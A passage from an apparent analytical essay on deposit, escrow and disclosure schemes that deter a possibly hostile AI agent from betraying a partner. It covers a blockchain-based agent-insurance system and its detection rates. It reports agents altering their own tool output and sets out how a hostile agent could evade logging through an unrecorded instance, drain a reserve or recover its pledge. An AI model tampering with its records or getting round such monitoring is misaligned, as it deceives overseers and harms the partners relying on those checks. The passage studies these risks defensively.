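But in April 2023, a validator broke the rule on purpose and took about $20 million from automated traders. Its stake was worth less than $60,000, so even losing all of it would have cost far less than the validator gained. Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss of this kind to warn that monitoring and penalties fail if a single betrayal can be hugely profitable. They prefer cryptographic proofs that a program has done what it promised, but in 2023 such proofs made even small AI models run 10 to 20 times slower.

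Gatta and colleagues work out how a stake should grow with the business an agent handles. Using the earlier figures, suppose an agent earns a 2% fee and could steal half of what customers entrust to it. If locking up money costs it 1.5% per period, a stake of about 49% of the business makes theft unprofitable, even if the agent cares only about the current period. Locking up that stake costs an honest agent more than a third of its fees. Gatta and colleagues suggest investing the stake and paying the agent the return, or accepting tokens that are hard to sell. An agent gives up less by locking up such tokens, but it also loses less if it forfeits them.

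A penalty can also include exclusion. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) proposes that agents that lose their whole stake might have to put up a new one, and possibly pass a new review, before returning. But if A can return under another name, only the lost money deters it.

### A deposit system for AI agents

Proving that an AI agent misbehaved is usually harder than comparing two signatures. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a system for this that runs on Base, a blockchain connected to Ethereum. It works as follows:

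1. The company that provides the agent writes a promise as a rule that a program can check, such as "send e-mail only to these addresses". It deposits a reserve in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that pays out money under fixed rules. The contract stores a fingerprint of the promise so that the company can't change it later.
2. As the agent works, software records each action it takes through a tool. After every record, the software signs a fingerprint of the log so far and sends it to the user. It also posts fingerprints to the blockchain at intervals.
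3. A user who spots a violation files a claim and puts up a bond.
4. The company has three days to send the full log to an independent verifier, who compares it with the fingerprints and applies the rule.
5. If the agent broke the promise, or if the log is missing or altered, the contract pays the user from the reserve and returns the bond. Otherwise, the company gets the bond.

The signed fingerprints are there because agents sometimes tamper with their own records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which the agents altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

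The system costs less than a cent per session in blockchain fees. Hua and colleagues tested it on the live blockchain with 16 claims, none of them from real disputes. They also applied it to recorded runs from three standard tests of AI agents to see how often it would catch a violation.

| | Ordinary logs | Improved logs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation that the system caught | 451 of 709 (63.6%) | 566 of 709 (79.8%) |
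| Runs without a violation that it flagged anyway | 20 of 298 (6.7%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

The improved logs recorded details such as a user's permission in a fixed format instead of leaving them in the conversation. But the averages combine very different detection rates. The system caught over 90% of successful attacks in which a planted instruction hijacked the agent. When customer service agents broke company policy, it caught 16% to 19% of cases with ordinary logs and about 60% with the improved ones. At a 60% detection rate, A's deposit would have to exceed $367,000.

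These rates also assume that the company installs the recording software honestly and that the agent can't get around it. A hostile A could behave perfectly in the recorded session while an unrecorded instance uses B's passwords to break in. B therefore needs to monitor its own systems for break-ins, and the agreement should count any misuse of the passwords as a betrayal, whichever instance is responsible.

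The reserve also has a weakness, because it covers all the company's users and the contract pays claims in the order they arrive. Hua and colleagues point out that a company that knows how to make its own agent break a promise could file claims against itself and empty the reserve before its victims can collect. This would be publicly visible and ruin the company's reputation, but a hostile A might need to do it only once.

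### False accusations and dishonest holders

A deposit also puts honest agents at risk. If an honest A loses its deposit by mistake with probability *f*, good behavior protects the money less well, and the rule becomes

(*q* − *f*) × *D* > 220,000

With the improved logs, *q* is 79.8% and the false alarm rate is 7.4%, so the deposit must exceed about $304,000. An honest A can expect to lose $22,500 to false alarms and $4,600 in interest, which leaves it $53,000 of its $80,000. If *q* is 80% and the false alarm rate is above about 21%, an honest A is better off turning down the deal. Raub similarly concludes, in general terms, that a pledge must not be too valuable if its giver can lose it through bad luck.

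B might also accuse A falsely to get the money, which the claimant's bond is meant to deter. If a false claim succeeds 7.4% of the time and wins B the whole $304,000, a bond of more than about $24,000 makes lying unprofitable on average. The bond must be higher if B can fake evidence or choose the cases most likely to fool the verifier.

Another solution is to destroy the forfeited money or give it to a charity, so that B gains nothing by lying. But B then gets no compensation for a real break-in, and it could still threaten to accuse A unless A pays it off. Compensation seems to matter to people, since Raub reports that in experiments, pledges that compensated the other side had a strong effect on trust and cooperation. A compromise would be to pay B part of the deposit and destroy or donate the rest.

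The holder or arbitrator may be dishonest as well. Sun and colleagues note that a mediator can accept bribes at little risk if no single participant can prove that it cheated. They cite lawsuits over Google's advertising auctions as a reminder that even a company with a reputation to protect may misuse such a position. In the three-key escrow, a corrupt arbitrator needs only B's help to take A's money.

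Automatic forfeiture removes the need for an arbitrator, but only for offenses that software can prove. Hua and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs could eventually replace their verifier. For offenses that require judgment, A and B can appoint five arbitrators and require three to agree, so a briber has to corrupt three without any of the five reporting it.

### Chips held abroad

No court could reliably take a deposit from a great power. Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could still use an escrow to back its promise of restraint toward its rivals, and they see three difficulties.

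The first is when to return the deposit. If the United States got its money back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips, which could stay in escrow indefinitely while their owner keeps using them. The United States could house many of them in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the United States could get its deposit back some years after its AI reached an agreed level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

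Another problem is that a deposit large enough to deter an aggressive country may be politically impossible, and the deposit would matter less as AI made that country richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or pledging things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artifacts.

Finally, a country with overwhelming power might take the deposit back by force. This is harder if the holder can destroy the chips as soon as it sees an attack on a rival, because the country then has to strike the holder and the rival at the same time.

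A could use the same method on a smaller scale. Suppose its owner moves $400,000 worth of servers to an independent data center abroad and keeps using them from there. An honest A gives up only the moving expenses and some connection speed, since the servers go on earning money. But the servers lose value as newer chips appear. If they lose 30% each year, they will be worth less than $275,000 after about 13 months, which matters for a lasting partnership but not for a seven-day exchange.

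Theft is a danger in the case of A and B too, because A owns an intrusion tool and, if hostile, might use it on the data center or the escrow company to recover its pledge. B should prefer a holder that can enforce the forfeiture offline, for example by having a guard disconnect the servers by hand.

### Secrets that A cannot take back

Copying makes a deletion easy to undo, but it also makes a disclosure permanent, because the agent can't make the recipient forget its copy of the secret.

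A secret can be a hostage. Raub cites Schelling's example of a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. A could similarly give B evidence that would ruin A if it became public. But B can't return the secret after seven days, so an honest A would remain open to blackmail long after the exchange.

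Revealing a secret is safer for A when the secret is useful only for attacking B. Suppose A's tool exploits a flaw in B's software that nobody else has noticed. If A describes the flaw and B fixes it, every copy of the tool stops working against B, including any copy on a hidden memory stick and any version that A later rebuilds from notes, so B doesn't need to search for copies. B can also check for itself that the flaw was real and that the fix works.

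States could send such signals to each other. Intelligence agencies collect undisclosed software flaws for use in espionage and sabotage. In his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, the political scientist Ben Buchanan suggested that a state could show good intentions by revealing some of these flaws. A state that reports a flaw to the software's maker gives up a means of attack, and rivals can see the flaw and install the fix.

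The flaw stays useful to attackers until their targets install the fix. In March 2017, Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had exploited for years. A month later, an anonymous group published the agency's stolen attack code. In May, a malicious program called WannaCry used that code to infect hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners hadn't updated them. AI makes delays in updating more dangerous. In Moonshot's test, even the version of Kimi with reduced hacking ability could exploit 81% of recently disclosed flaws.

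A should therefore tell B and the software's maker first and publish only after a fix is available. Makers often need weeks to produce one, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally allows them 90 days. If the exchange lasts seven days, B can't wait that long and may have to disconnect the affected system or block the attack some other way.

How much this costs A depends on who learns the secret. If A tells only B, an honest A can keep selling security tests to other customers and loses almost nothing, while a hostile A loses its extra $220,000. But A has to trust B not to sell the flaw or use it against others. If A publishes the flaw and everyone fixes it, the tool may become worthless. An honest A that values the tool at $150,000 would not publish the flaw for an $80,000 deal.

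Some irreversible disclosures do not protect B. If A's owner publishes the weights of its model, it can never withdraw them and may lose paying customers. But A can still use the model to break into B's systems, and anyone else can now do the same.

Disclosure also can't show that A has revealed everything. If A knows five flaws, any one of which would let it in, it can reveal four and still earn its $300,000. B can confirm that the four are real but can't rule out a fifth. An agent that knows many secret flaws gives up the least by revealing a few, so B learns little about A's intentions from the offer. A may also choose flaws that the maker was about to fix, or find new ones during the exchange.

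Even so, an incomplete disclosure can be enough. Suppose B has made its repairs and thinks there is a 50% chance that a hostile A still has another way in. The chance of a break-in falls from 10% to 5%, and agreeing now gains B $26,000 on average, whereas before the disclosure it would have lost B $28,000. If B puts the chance of another way in at 80%, the risk of a break-in is 8%, which is above B's limit of 7.4%, and B should decline.
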